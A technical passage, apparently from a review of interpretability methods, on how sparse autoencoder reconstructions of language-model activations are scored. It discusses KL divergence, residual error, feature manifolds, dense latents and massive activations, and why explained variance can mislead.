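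Wes Gurnee, an interpretability researcher, objected that a reconstruction can get a perfect recovered cross-entropy score while changing the model's other leading predictions, as long as the probability of the correct token stays the same. For example, suppose the original model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, the loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats because the probabilities of the other two tokens have swapped.

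Recovered cross-entropy can even exceed 100%, since an error may happen to improve a prediction. *C²R* (2026) reports full recovery for every SAE design it tested except Matryoshka. KL divergence cannot be negative, so improvements on some tokens cannot cancel damage elsewhere, and a perfect score requires that no probability change. The usual KL score, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) defines it, is

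$$1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original} \,\Vert\, \text{spliced})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original} \,\Vert\, \text{zeroed})}$$

and so inherits the problem of the lenient baseline.

Some researchers don't want an SAE to preserve every probability. If the original model gives the correct token a much higher probability than the spliced model does, the reconstruction has probably lost something worth explaining. Differences among incorrect tokens may be noise, and an explanation could be better if it ignored them. But a researcher may want to know why a model is confidently wrong, and cross-entropy doesn't reward a reconstruction for preserving the mistake. KL divergence is a reasonable compromise because it gives little weight to tokens that were unlikely under the original model. To judge how much divergence to expect from harmless noise, researchers still need to compare the reconstruction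 error with other errors of the same size.

### SAE errors compared with random errors

In March 2024, Gurnee made such a comparison on GPT-2 small, using 2 million tokens. He replaced each activation with its SAE reconstruction, then with a random point at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstruction raised both KL divergence and loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer. The gap persisted when he replaced the activation at only one token in a passage, so it did not depend on errors accumulating across the text. Shrinkage did not explain the gap either. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

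Gurnee called the errors pathological. If SAEs systematically lose the information that most affects the model's output, reducing squared error further might not make their reconstructions more faithful. But the result depends on what counts as an ordinary error. He chose the directions of his random points isotropically, so every direction was equally likely, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

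The approximation for small errors shows why this matters. For errors of length $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, the average KL divergence is about

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(F)}{d} \;\text{ for isotropic errors,} \qquad \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(F\Sigma)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)} \;\text{ for errors that vary as activations do,}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. The second is larger whenever the model is more sensitive in the directions where its activations vary most. We would expect that of a trained model, because those directions carry most of the information that reaches the later layers. Even a harmless-looking error could then seem pathological beside an isotropic one.

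Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) adjusted for this in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* by generating random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. They found that moving an activation towards one of these changed the output much more than moving it in an isotropic random direction, and that moving it towards another real activation changed the output even more. They suggested that the model corrects small errors and that movements along true features overcome this correction sooner.

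Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in that comparison. Moving from an activation $x$ towards a target $t$ means adding a multiple of $t - x$, which partly erases $x$. An SAE's error does not necessarily do this. Their improved baseline uses the difference between two random activations with the right covariance, neither of which is the original. With this change, most of the apparent advantage of real activations over random ones disappeared. Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post saying he was less confident in its results on sensitive directions.

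They then repeated Gurnee's experiment. The SAE errors still did far more damage than isotropic ones, but on average they did about as much as the improved baseline. At layer 6, the two were nearly equal across SAEs with a range of $L_0$ values. The match varied considerably between layers, so the new baseline explains the effect in general but not in every case. Both experiments used GPT-2 small, and their averages could hide individual reconstructions that fail badly, and Gurnee had found many of these.

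According to the follow-up, SAE errors are not unusually harmful for their size, but they are still harmful. An SAE's error does about as much damage as an equally large part of the ordinary difference between two activations, which suggests that the error contains much more than noise the model can ignore.

### Training on the model's output

If squared error gives the wrong weight to different mistakes, an obvious remedy is to train the SAE on the model's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did so by replacing the reconstruction term in the usual loss with the KL divergence between the original and spliced predictions:

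$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \phi\,\lVert z\rVert_1$$

Here $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The language model's weights stay fixed, and gradients pass through its later layers to the SAE. On GPT-2 small, at the same $L_0$, the end-to-end SAEs raised cross-entropy by less than 45% as much as standard SAEs did. Braun and colleagues infer that standard SAEs use part of their capacity to represent structure in the data that matters little to the model's predictions.

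The method has a weakness that the researchers anticipated. Changes to $\hat x$ that do not affect the output cost nothing, so the SAE need not reproduce the activation. It could even send the later layers an unusual input that reaches the right prediction by a different route. Their second version therefore adds the squared error between the original and spliced activations at all later layers. They compared three SAEs with similar losses at layer 6:

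| | Standard | End-to-end | End-to-end with later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 69.4 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| Latents in use | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| Increase in loss (nats) | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| Similar latents from different seeds | yes | no | yes |

The plain end-to-end SAE reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard one at every later layer, which suggests that the model reached its predictions through different computations. The added term largely fixed this and made the latents reproducible. In automated tests, the latents of the SAE trained with the added term were at least as interpretable as those of the standard SAE.

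When an SAE is trained on recovered cross-entropy, a good score partly reflects the training objective, just as a low reconstruction loss does for a standard SAE. Braun and colleagues consider the objection from Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise it. They reply that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of the network's performance, so it is right to optimise for performance. That is a reasonable goal, but their own plain end-to-end SAEs show that the output can be right even when the internal computation has changed, so performance alone cannot identify an explanation of the original network.

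Lee and Heimersheim tested whether end-to-end latents influence the model more than standard ones. They moved activations along the directions of individual latents and measured the change in output. At roughly equal $L_0$, the plain end-to-end latents had the least effect of the three kinds, and those trained with the later-layer term had no more effect than the standard ones. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end directions are more isotropic, and they note that equal $L_0$ may not be a fair basis for comparison. Even so, the result counts against treating a lower spliced loss as proof that each latent affects the model's output more.

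Training through the language model also takes a lot of compute. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, instead trained SAEs on squared error and added KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. This final stage reduced the increase in cross-entropy by 20–50%. On Gemma-2-2B, the whole method took about half as long as full end-to-end training and matched or beat it at three of four sparsity levels, but did worse at the sparsest, with 20 active latents.

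The fine-tuning had mixed effects on other tests. ReLU SAEs improved on probing and causal editing but got worse at removing spurious cues. TopK SAEs changed less, improving on some tests and getting worse on others. SAEs trained end-to-end from the start had similar cross-entropy to the fine-tuned ones but scored notably lower on several tests, including causal editing and absorption. Karvonen suggests a possible cause unrelated to the objective. End-to-end training processes tokens in their original order, so each batch contains highly correlated activations. He also suggests that end-to-end latents may be closer to the model's real computation but less tidy, which would lower their scores on these tests.

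### Different latents behind the same score

In some experiments, Karvonen improved the score without changing when any latent fires. He left the SAE unchanged and added a small trained correction to its output, $\hat x + UV\hat x$, where $U$ and $V$ are low-rank matrices. Apart from the bias, this is equivalent to replacing every decoder direction $w$ with $(I + UV)w$. The correction gave about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the SAE, and adding it after fine-tuning brought little more. Much of the excess loss in standard SAEs therefore seems to come from a simple error common to the whole reconstruction, and that error is weak evidence about whether individual latents represent the right concepts.

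Chen and colleagues went further and left the directions unchanged too. They inserted frozen SAEs into Gemma-2 models and trained small adapters in the layers after them, so that the language model learned to work with the imperfect reconstruction. This removed 30–55% of the increase in loss. Recovered cross-entropy rose even though the dictionary and its activations did not change. The adapted model is no longer the one the researcher set out to explain, so the improvement can't be attributed to the SAE alone.

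SAEs with similar recovered cross-entropy can also have very different dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared SAEs trained on as few as 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, recovered cross-entropy was only modestly below its final value, but for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents had a strict one-to-one match in the 500-million-token SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29% had a match, although recovered cross-entropy had almost no room left to improve.

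Part of this contrast may come from the scale, because Ghosh and colleagues also use zero ablation, which makes differences in loss look small. The low match rate does not prove that either dictionary is wrong. If the model has many more features than the SAE has latents, two SAEs could each find a different set of true features. They could also have found different mixtures of features that reconstruct about as well. Recovered cross-entropy cannot distinguish these cases, because it tests only the sum of the active latents.

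## The part of the activation that the dictionary leaves unexplained

The residual, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activation that the active latents fail to reproduce. Some papers call it dark matter. The fidelity scores depend on its size or its effect, but do not show what it contains. The latents may all be correct if the residual consists of rare features that the SAE has not yet learned. But the residual can also arise because latents point in the wrong direction or fire at the wrong times, in which case the dictionary is wrong even about the part of the activation it appears to explain.

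### An error that levels off

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the normalised error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4, as a function of the number of latents $n$ and the number active $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens, but the second does not depend on $n$, so it sets a floor on the error. With $k=32$, the formula gives an FVU of about 0.42 for 131,000 latents and 0.30 for 16 million, with a floor of 0.20. Two-thirds of the error at 16 million latents would therefore remain no matter how many more were added. Raising $k$ to 128 lowers the floor only to 0.18.

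Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, because an infinitely wide SAE can reconstruct anything. The constant therefore describes how the curve bends over the widths they tested and cannot be a true limit. They suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the less structured ones need far more latents. On pure Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions, the error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for real activations from GPT-2 small. Doubling the width removes about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on activations. Over any practical range of widths, the error from a noise-like component would look almost constant.

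But noise is only one possible explanation, and the curve alone gives no reason to prefer it. Researchers have to look at the residual itself to learn more.

### Predicting the residual from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the residuals of 329 publicly released SAEs. Most came from Gemma Scope, a collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, and the rest from Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and dropped the first 200 positions of each, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted two regressions on 150,000 of them and tested the fits on the other 97,000:

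$$\lVert e\rVert^2 \approx a^\top x, \qquad e \approx Bx$$

The first regression predicts the size of the residual from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. It explained 70–95% of the variance in size for most SAEs, though it did worse in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity, the activation's norm or the number of active latents, did much worse except in the earliest layers.

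A linear prediction of a squared length sounds unlikely to work, but it is what one would expect if the residual were a sum of missing features. Suppose a vector is a sum of orthogonal unit directions $y_i$, where each coefficient $w_i$ is either 0 or a fixed value $s_i$. Then $w_i^2 = s_i w_i$, and so

$$\Bigl\lVert \sum_i w_i y_i \Bigr\rVert^2 = \sum_i w_i^2 = \sum_i s_i w_i = \Bigl(\sum_i s_i y_i\Bigr)^{\!\top} \sum_i w_i y_i$$

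The squared length is exactly linear in the vector, but only approximately so if the magnitudes vary. For coefficients with a Poisson distribution of mean 1, the paper's formula gives a correlation of about 0.90, although the paper reports 0.73.

The second regression predicts the residual's direction as well as its size. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, and less for SAEs with more latents or a higher $L_0$. Engels and colleagues checked whether shrinkage alone could account for this, since a reconstruction that is uniformly too short leaves a residual parallel to the activation. The predicted residual had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, which suggests that shrinkage was not the whole explanation.

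They also found that wide and narrow SAEs reconstruct the same tokens poorly. They could predict a larger SAE's error on each token well by multiplying a smaller SAE's error by a single constant, though less well as the difference in size grew. Extra latents therefore seem to lower the error a little everywhere without fixing the hardest contexts.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call $Bx$ the linear error and the rest of the residual, $e - Bx$, the nonlinear error. If an SAE misses one direction of the activation and reconstructs the rest exactly, the residual is the activation's component along that direction, so all of the error is linear. But suppose a feature's strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and its latent reproduces it exactly above 0.5 but is zero below. The residual then rises with the feature up to 0.5 and is zero above that. A linear fit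 explains 20% of the residual's variance, and the other 80% is nonlinear error.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, nonlinear error was a roughly constant share of the activation's variance across dictionary widths at a fixed $L_0$. Extra latents improved reconstruction almost entirely by reducing linear error. This also held for individual tokens. In other layers, nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, but the collection contains few SAEs at each sparsity for those layers. Raising $L_0$ reduced nonlinear error.

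If the trend in the middle layers continues, very wide SAEs would still leave all of the nonlinear error. They would also leave some linear error, because the floor fitted to the total error is higher than the constant nonlinear error. Gao and colleagues' single floor would then have at least two sources.

Engels and colleagues propose a model to explain this. The activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense part, and the SAE has latents for the $m$ most common features. The residual then has three terms:

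$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i y_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense structure}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i\le m}\bigl(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\bigr)}_{\text{introduced error}}$$

The hats mark the SAE's estimates of directions and coefficients. The hypothesis is that linear error consists mostly of dense structure and features missing from the dictionary, while nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes the SAE makes on features it has already learned.

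### Tests of the two parts

Engels and colleagues then tested whether the two kinds of error differ. The length of the linear error was easier to predict from the activation than that of the nonlinear error. They also took the residuals of a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 16,000 latents, in which the two kinds of error were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each kind. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on nonlinear error. In an automated interpretability test of 1,000 latents from each new SAE, the latents for linear error scored about five percentage points higher.

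They take these results as evidence that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because both tests favour linear error by construction. If the activation is a sparse sum of features, then for any matrix $B$, $Bx$ is a sparse sum with the same coefficients and different directions. We should therefore expect $Bx$ to behave much like an ordinary activation even if it contains no missing features. The differences between the new SAEs are also small, and a dictionary that explains 41% of the nonlinear error has clearly found structure in it.

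The researchers also tested whether nonlinear error affects the language model's predictions. They added each part of the residual back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the increase in cross-entropy disappeared. Both parts helped roughly in proportion to their size, with perhaps slightly more benefit from linear error. Nonlinear error therefore does affect the predictions, which is consistent with Lee and Heimersheim's results for SAE errors as a whole.

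The researchers also tried two ways to reduce nonlinear error. The first kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that picks latents one after another, with the same number of active latents per token. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but nonlinear error hardly changed. If the encoder's poor choice of latents were the main cause, a better search should have helped more. The dictionary and the limit on active latents are therefore more likely sources of introduced error. The limit would also explain why nonlinear error falls as $L_0$ rises but not as width does. When an input has more features than the SAE may use, which ones it drops depends on how strong the others are, and that is not a linear function of the activation.

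The second attempt used information from earlier in the model. The residual stream after layer 20 is the sum of the stream after layer 19 and the outputs of one attention block and one MLP. SAE reconstructions of these three components predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20 and 6–10% of the whole residual. The layer-20 reconstruction itself predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this figure is not very informative because nonlinear error is defined as $x - \hat{x} - Bx$, which includes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

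### Absent features, dense structure or the SAE's own mistakes

The competing explanations lead to different predictions and different ways to reduce the error. The table adds tiling, in which many latents each cover part of one curved feature.

| Source of the residual | Effect of more latents at the same $L_0$ | Likely kind of error | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features not yet learned | Error falls as rarer features get latents | Linear, unless they overlap with learned features | Wider dictionaries, more data |
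| Dense structure | Little change | Linear, if it has dimensions of its own | A small dense channel beside the SAE |
| Tiling of curved features | Error falls, often slowly | Mostly nonlinear | Groups of latents as the unit of analysis |
| Error introduced by the SAE | Little change | Mostly nonlinear, on Engels and colleagues' assumption | Higher $L_0$, better directions or a better encoder |

Some of the residual almost certainly consists of features missing from the dictionary. Linear error falls as dictionaries widen, and the SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* largely missed rare features. But missing features do not easily explain an error that stays constant even when the dictionary is many times wider.

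A single explained-variance figure cannot distinguish these sources. If exactly one feature fires on each input and all feature directions are orthogonal, two different SAEs can both have an explained variance of 0.80. One has perfect latents for the features that carry 80% of the variance and no latents for the others. The other has a latent for every feature, but each points about 27 degrees away from the correct direction.

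Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts does not settle this case either, because the residual is a linear function of the activation in both SAEs. In the second SAE, this is because each feature always produces an error proportional to its own strength. Engels and colleagues assume that introduced error has no linear part, and they acknowledge that their estimates would be inaccurate if it did. There is some reason to think it does, since Karvonen's small linear correction to the SAE's output lowered the spliced loss.

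Absent features can also produce nonlinear error when features share dimensions, so the opposite confusion is possible too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the simplest case. A ReLU can recover two sparse features almost fully from a single dimension, while any linear readout misses at least half of the variance of each. If an SAE had learned only one of them, about half of the error from the missing one would count as nonlinear.

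With many features, the effect can be large. Suppose the learned and the missing features fire independently, both groups spread evenly over all dimensions, and the missing ones carry a share $m$ of the variance. The best linear prediction of the residual is then $mx$, and the nonlinear error is

$$(1-m)^2 m + m^2(1-m) = m(1-m)$$

At $m = 0.3$, this comes to 0.21, so 70% of the residual would count as nonlinear even though the SAE reconstructs every feature in its dictionary perfectly.

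Something similar happened when Engels and colleagues checked their method. In one check, they used an SAE's own reconstructions as data, so they knew all the features, and added one kind of noise to imitate dense structure and another to imitate the error an SAE introduces. Their estimates correlated with the two kinds of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. However, random noise added to the output cannot imitate latents that are wrong in a consistent direction. In a second check, they built data from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and removed some of the features. The method should have found no nonlinear error, but the variance it failed to explain followed a parabola that peaked when about half the features were missing, much as the formula above predicts. They attribute the failure to random vectors being a poor imitation of real activations.

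That may be right, since real features seem to share dimensions in a more orderly way. Nonlinear error in the middle layers also stays constant as the dictionary widens, which counts against overlap as the main cause. If widening a dictionary lowered $m$ from 0.3 to 0.2, nonlinear error should fall from 0.21 to 0.16 under the formula. Introduced error is therefore still the better explanation for those layers, but how much of the residual it accounts for is uncertain.

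### Feature manifolds

Some concepts vary in more than one dimension, unlike the features described so far, each of which is a single direction with a varying strength. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations of Llama 3.1 8B for concepts such as days of the week, colours, ages and temperatures, and found that they lie along smooth curves and surfaces. Researchers call these feature manifolds. Moving an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses this geometry.

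An SAE can represent a circle with four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, which reconstruct every point exactly if two of them can be active at once. It can also tile the circle with latents that each cover one arc, so that only one is active at a time. With the best coefficient at each point, tiling leaves about 18% of the variance unexplained with 4 equal arcs, 5% with 8 and 0.6% with 24. Tiling halves $L_0$ but needs many more latents to keep the error small. The remaining error is almost all nonlinear: with eight arcs, a linear map from the activation can predict only 5% of the residual's variance, because the error grows from the middle of every arc towards both edges.

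Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether tiling could use up latents that an SAE needs for rarer features. They assume that features occupy orthogonal subspaces and that each latent serves one feature. Training then amounts to dividing $N$ latents among the features so as to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

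where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ fires and $L_i(n_i)$ is its loss, including the sparsity penalty, when it has $n_i$ latents. If every feature is a single direction of fixed strength, one latent is enough for each, and a wider SAE simply adds the next most frequent feature.

When a feature is a manifold, adding latents to represent it can keep lowering the loss. Suppose that firing rates fall with feature rank $i$ as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents represent it. The number of features with at least one latent then grows in proportion to the total number of latents, $N$, if $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, but only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ if $\beta$ is smaller. In the second case, the proportion of latents that represent new features tends to zero. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, where only the most frequent feature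 was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents represented 3 million features, and nearly all of its other latents tiled the manifold.

Total loss follows a power law in both cases, $N^{-\alpha}$ in the first and $N^{-\beta}$ in the second. A smooth scaling curve therefore doesn't show whether the dictionary keeps finding new features or keeps dividing the same few into smaller pieces.

Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to real SAEs. When they trained SAEs on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a $\beta$ of about 0.05. But when the distance from the centre also varied, as it does for features that fire with different intensity, the SAEs stopped benefiting from additional latents at about two per dimension, one for each sign. They consider the case with varying distance more realistic and call it probably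 the strongest argument against harmful tiling.

Their evidence from real models also gives little sign of large-scale tiling. Latents that tile one manifold finely should have near-duplicates, but few latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs did. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined, none of those neighbours fired at all over more than 250 million tokens. SAEs on the image model Inception-v1 had more near-duplicates, but these could be redundant copies of the same latent.

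To estimate $\alpha$, they measured how firing rates decline from the more to the less frequent latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs, found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and inferred an $\alpha$ of 0.5–0.7. However, their own formula gives a slope of $-(1+\alpha)$, so these measurements would make $\alpha$ negative and suggest the harmless case. They also warn that absorption and tiling distort the relation between the firing rates of latents and those of features.

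Tiling can also make latents hard to interpret while leaving little residual. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE with accurate reconstructions must preserve a manifold's geometry, but may do so through scattered latents that make no sense individually. In synthetic data with known manifolds, their SAEs represented each manifold with a compact group of latents only near an $L_0$ of 4. At lower values, the SAEs split each manifold among unrelated groups of latents, and at higher values, many redundant latents fired at each point. In real models, they found a mixture of compact groups and tiles. Someone who studied only the residual would miss this problem, because the badly organised manifold is in the part that the SAE explains.

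### The residual in circuit analysis

Researchers who trace circuits want to know which latents in one layer affect which latents in the next, and how these affect the output. Because the reconstruction is incomplete, they usually add the residual back as an extra "error node". Samuel Marks and his co-authors did so in their 2024 work on sparse feature circuits, and Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing method does the same for the outputs of MLPs. The model then computes exactly what it did before. For a small change in the activation, let $g$ be the sensitivity of the output to each direction. The activation's contribution divides into

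$$g^\top x = \sum_j z_j\, g^\top w_j + g^\top b_D + g^\top e$$

Every term in the sum except the last belongs to a latent that people can try to interpret. The last term belongs to the error node, which has an effect but comes with no description of what it represents.

Explained variance makes the residual look smaller than it is, because it uses squared lengths, whereas the effect in the formula is proportional to length. With an explained variance of 0.90, the typical length of the residual is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 32%, of the typical length of the activation measured from its mean. With 0.80 it is 45%. Explained variance can be even more misleading when a few directions account for most of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found an explained variance of 99.96%, but 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction was unexplained.

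An activation component's share of the variance is an uncertain guide to its effect on the output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and others built directions from the model's sensitivity instead of its variance. The part of a concept's vector that 16 such directions could represent typically had only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in only 5%. The experiment used proprietary models and did not test whether SAEs capture the small part, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. But it shows that a residual with a small share of the variance could, in principle, contain much of what determines an answer.

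The meaning of an error node depends on where the residual comes from. If the residual contains a feature missing from the dictionary, the node stands for a real variable in the model, and a wider dictionary might identify it. If a latent fires when its feature is absent from the activation, the error node has to cancel that latent's contribution, and the circuit diagram shows two opposing effects where the model has none. Engels and colleagues note that large error terms complicate circuit analysis, and suggest using earlier SAE outputs to account for some of them. At the layer they tested, this would explain at most about a tenth of the residual.

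## How dense latents and dominant directions raise the scores

An SAE can raise its explained variance cheaply by concentrating on the parts of the activation that vary most, because $L_0$ counts how many latents fire and ignores how much each one contributes. Average $L_0$ is the sum of the latents' firing rates:

$$L_0 = \sum_j p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of inputs on which latent $j$ is active. A latent that fires on half of all inputs adds 0.5 to $L_0$, less than 1% of the total in an SAE with an $L_0$ of 64, but it can account for a large share of the variance. Suppose one direction carries 20% of the variance, and activations are spread symmetrically around their mean along it. Latents cannot be negative, so the SAE needs one latent for each side of the mean. Together they add 1 to $L_0$ and up to 0.20 to explained variance, whether or not the direction corresponds to a single concept.

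The ReLU penalty is stricter because it grows with the size of each activation. If positions along the direction follow a normal distribution, the pair's summed activation averages 0.8 standard deviations, so a direction that varies more incurs a larger penalty.

Researchers usually call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which control only the number of active latents, tend to have more dense latents than Gated SAEs. In the discussion thread *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of JumpReLU's developers reported that replacing its $L_0$ penalty with a ReLU-style penalty gave a worse frontier. The developer guessed that this change would also get rid of the dense latents, but the team had not checked. If the guess is right, the $L_0$ penalty both improves the frontier and produces dense latents.

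Figures in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) imply that only about 105 of the 16,384 latents in an SAE on the final layer of Gemma 2 2B are dense. Together they add more than 10 to $L_0$. If the SAE's $L_0$ were 70, they would make up at least 15% of all firings but under 1% of the weight in an interpretability average that counts every latent equally. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that such averages fail to penalise SAEs whose frequent latents are hard to interpret, and they explored weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

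*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025), from DeepMind researchers, also tried to remove dense latents, by changing the JumpReLU sparsity penalty. A commenter objected that the latents might be the basis of a real dense subspace, in which case splitting them up would take the SAE further from the model's features even if interpretability scores improved. For example, under a hypothetical penalty on squared firing rates, one latent that fires on half of all inputs would add 0.25 to the penalty, while five that divide those inputs equally, each firing on a tenth of all inputs, would add 0.05 in total. The penalty would therefore favor splitting even where the model has a single dense feature.

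### Artefacts of the objective or real signals

Sun and colleagues argue that most dense latents reflect signals present in the activations, and are not a by-product of training as sceptics suspect. They took a TopK SAE trained on the final layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, and training for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents either.

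This is good evidence that dense latents depend on the training data, but weaker evidence that they are correct. The dense subspace probably carries much more variance than the control subspace did, and an SAE can reduce its squared error by covering a high-variance subspace with frequently active latents, whatever that subspace represents. A control subspace with equal variance would have made the test more informative.

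The researchers also found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, as expected if each pair represents a single line. Some dense latents track the token's distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant to almost every prediction. At the final layer, 21 dense latents raise or lower the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter.

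The best causal evidence comes from latents in a part of the activation that has little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing one of these directions changed the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, far more than removing random directions did. The change shrank when the researchers froze the scale of the normalisation step. The direction therefore seems to regulate how confident the model's predictions are.

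Other dense latents appear to carry a real signal without having a fixed meaning. In the middle layers, some pairs switch from one latent to the other when the text changes topic. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering the model towards one latent often moved its output towards the idea that latent had marked earlier in the same text. A judge rated 53–80% of cases unclear when it compared the output with examples from other texts, and 2–5% when the examples came from the same text.

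Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They also acknowledge that dense latents may span the right subspace without pointing along the right directions, because latents that are often active together can be recombined with little penalty. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop abstract, reports that the subspace is stable across training seeds but the individual latents are not.

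Both views can therefore be partly right, because the activations contain dense signals but the objective does not determine which latents should represent them. A high explained variance shows that an SAE covers the dense subspace, but many different sets of latents could do so.

### One direction with most of the variance

Delisle and Tan study an extreme form of this problem. In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first in a text, have enormous values, called massive activations, in a handful of dimensions. Early feed-forward layers produce these activations, and later attention heads attend heavily to the tokens that have them. In the middle layers of the ten models they tested, massive activations concentrated 70–99.9% of the variance in one direction, the first principal component.

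A small share of tokens can make one direction dominate the variance. In GPT-2, about 1.4% of tokens have very large activations. By a rough calculation, these tokens can put 97% of the variance on one direction if their activations are about 47 times as long as the typical variation in all other directions. The latents that reconstruct this direction need not be dense. On these tokens, a TopK SAE with $k=64$ uses about 63 latents with at least a slight component along the dominant direction, but averaged over all tokens, such latents account for only about 3.7 of the $L_0$ of 64.

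The effect on explained variance follows from splitting the error in two. Let $v$ be the dominant direction, with length 1, and let $e_\perp$ be the part of the error $e$ at right angles to it. By Pythagoras,

$$\lVert e\rVert^2 = (v^\top e)^2 + \lVert e_\perp\rVert^2$$

Let $w$ be the share of the total variance along $v$. Averaging both sides and dividing by the total variance gives

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_v + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_\perp$$

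where $\mathrm{FVU}_v$ and $\mathrm{FVU}_\perp$ are the fractions of variance unexplained along the dominant direction and outside it. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes and

$$\mathrm{FVU}_\perp \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1-w}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.99888 and the total FVU is 0.00037, an explained variance of 99.96%. Dividing the total FVU by $1 - w$, which is 0.00112, gives 0.33, so a third of the variance outside the dominant direction is unexplained. The total FVU understates this error by a factor of about 890. The table gives the same figures for other models.

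| Model | Variance on the dominant direction | Explained variance | Unexplained outside that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |

The SAEs for Qwen have the highest explained variance in the table but the worst reconstruction outside the dominant direction. The SAEs for Gemma-2-9B have the lowest explained variance, but they reconstruct the rest of the activation better than those for Qwen, Llama and Pythia. Explained variance is therefore a poor basis for comparing models.

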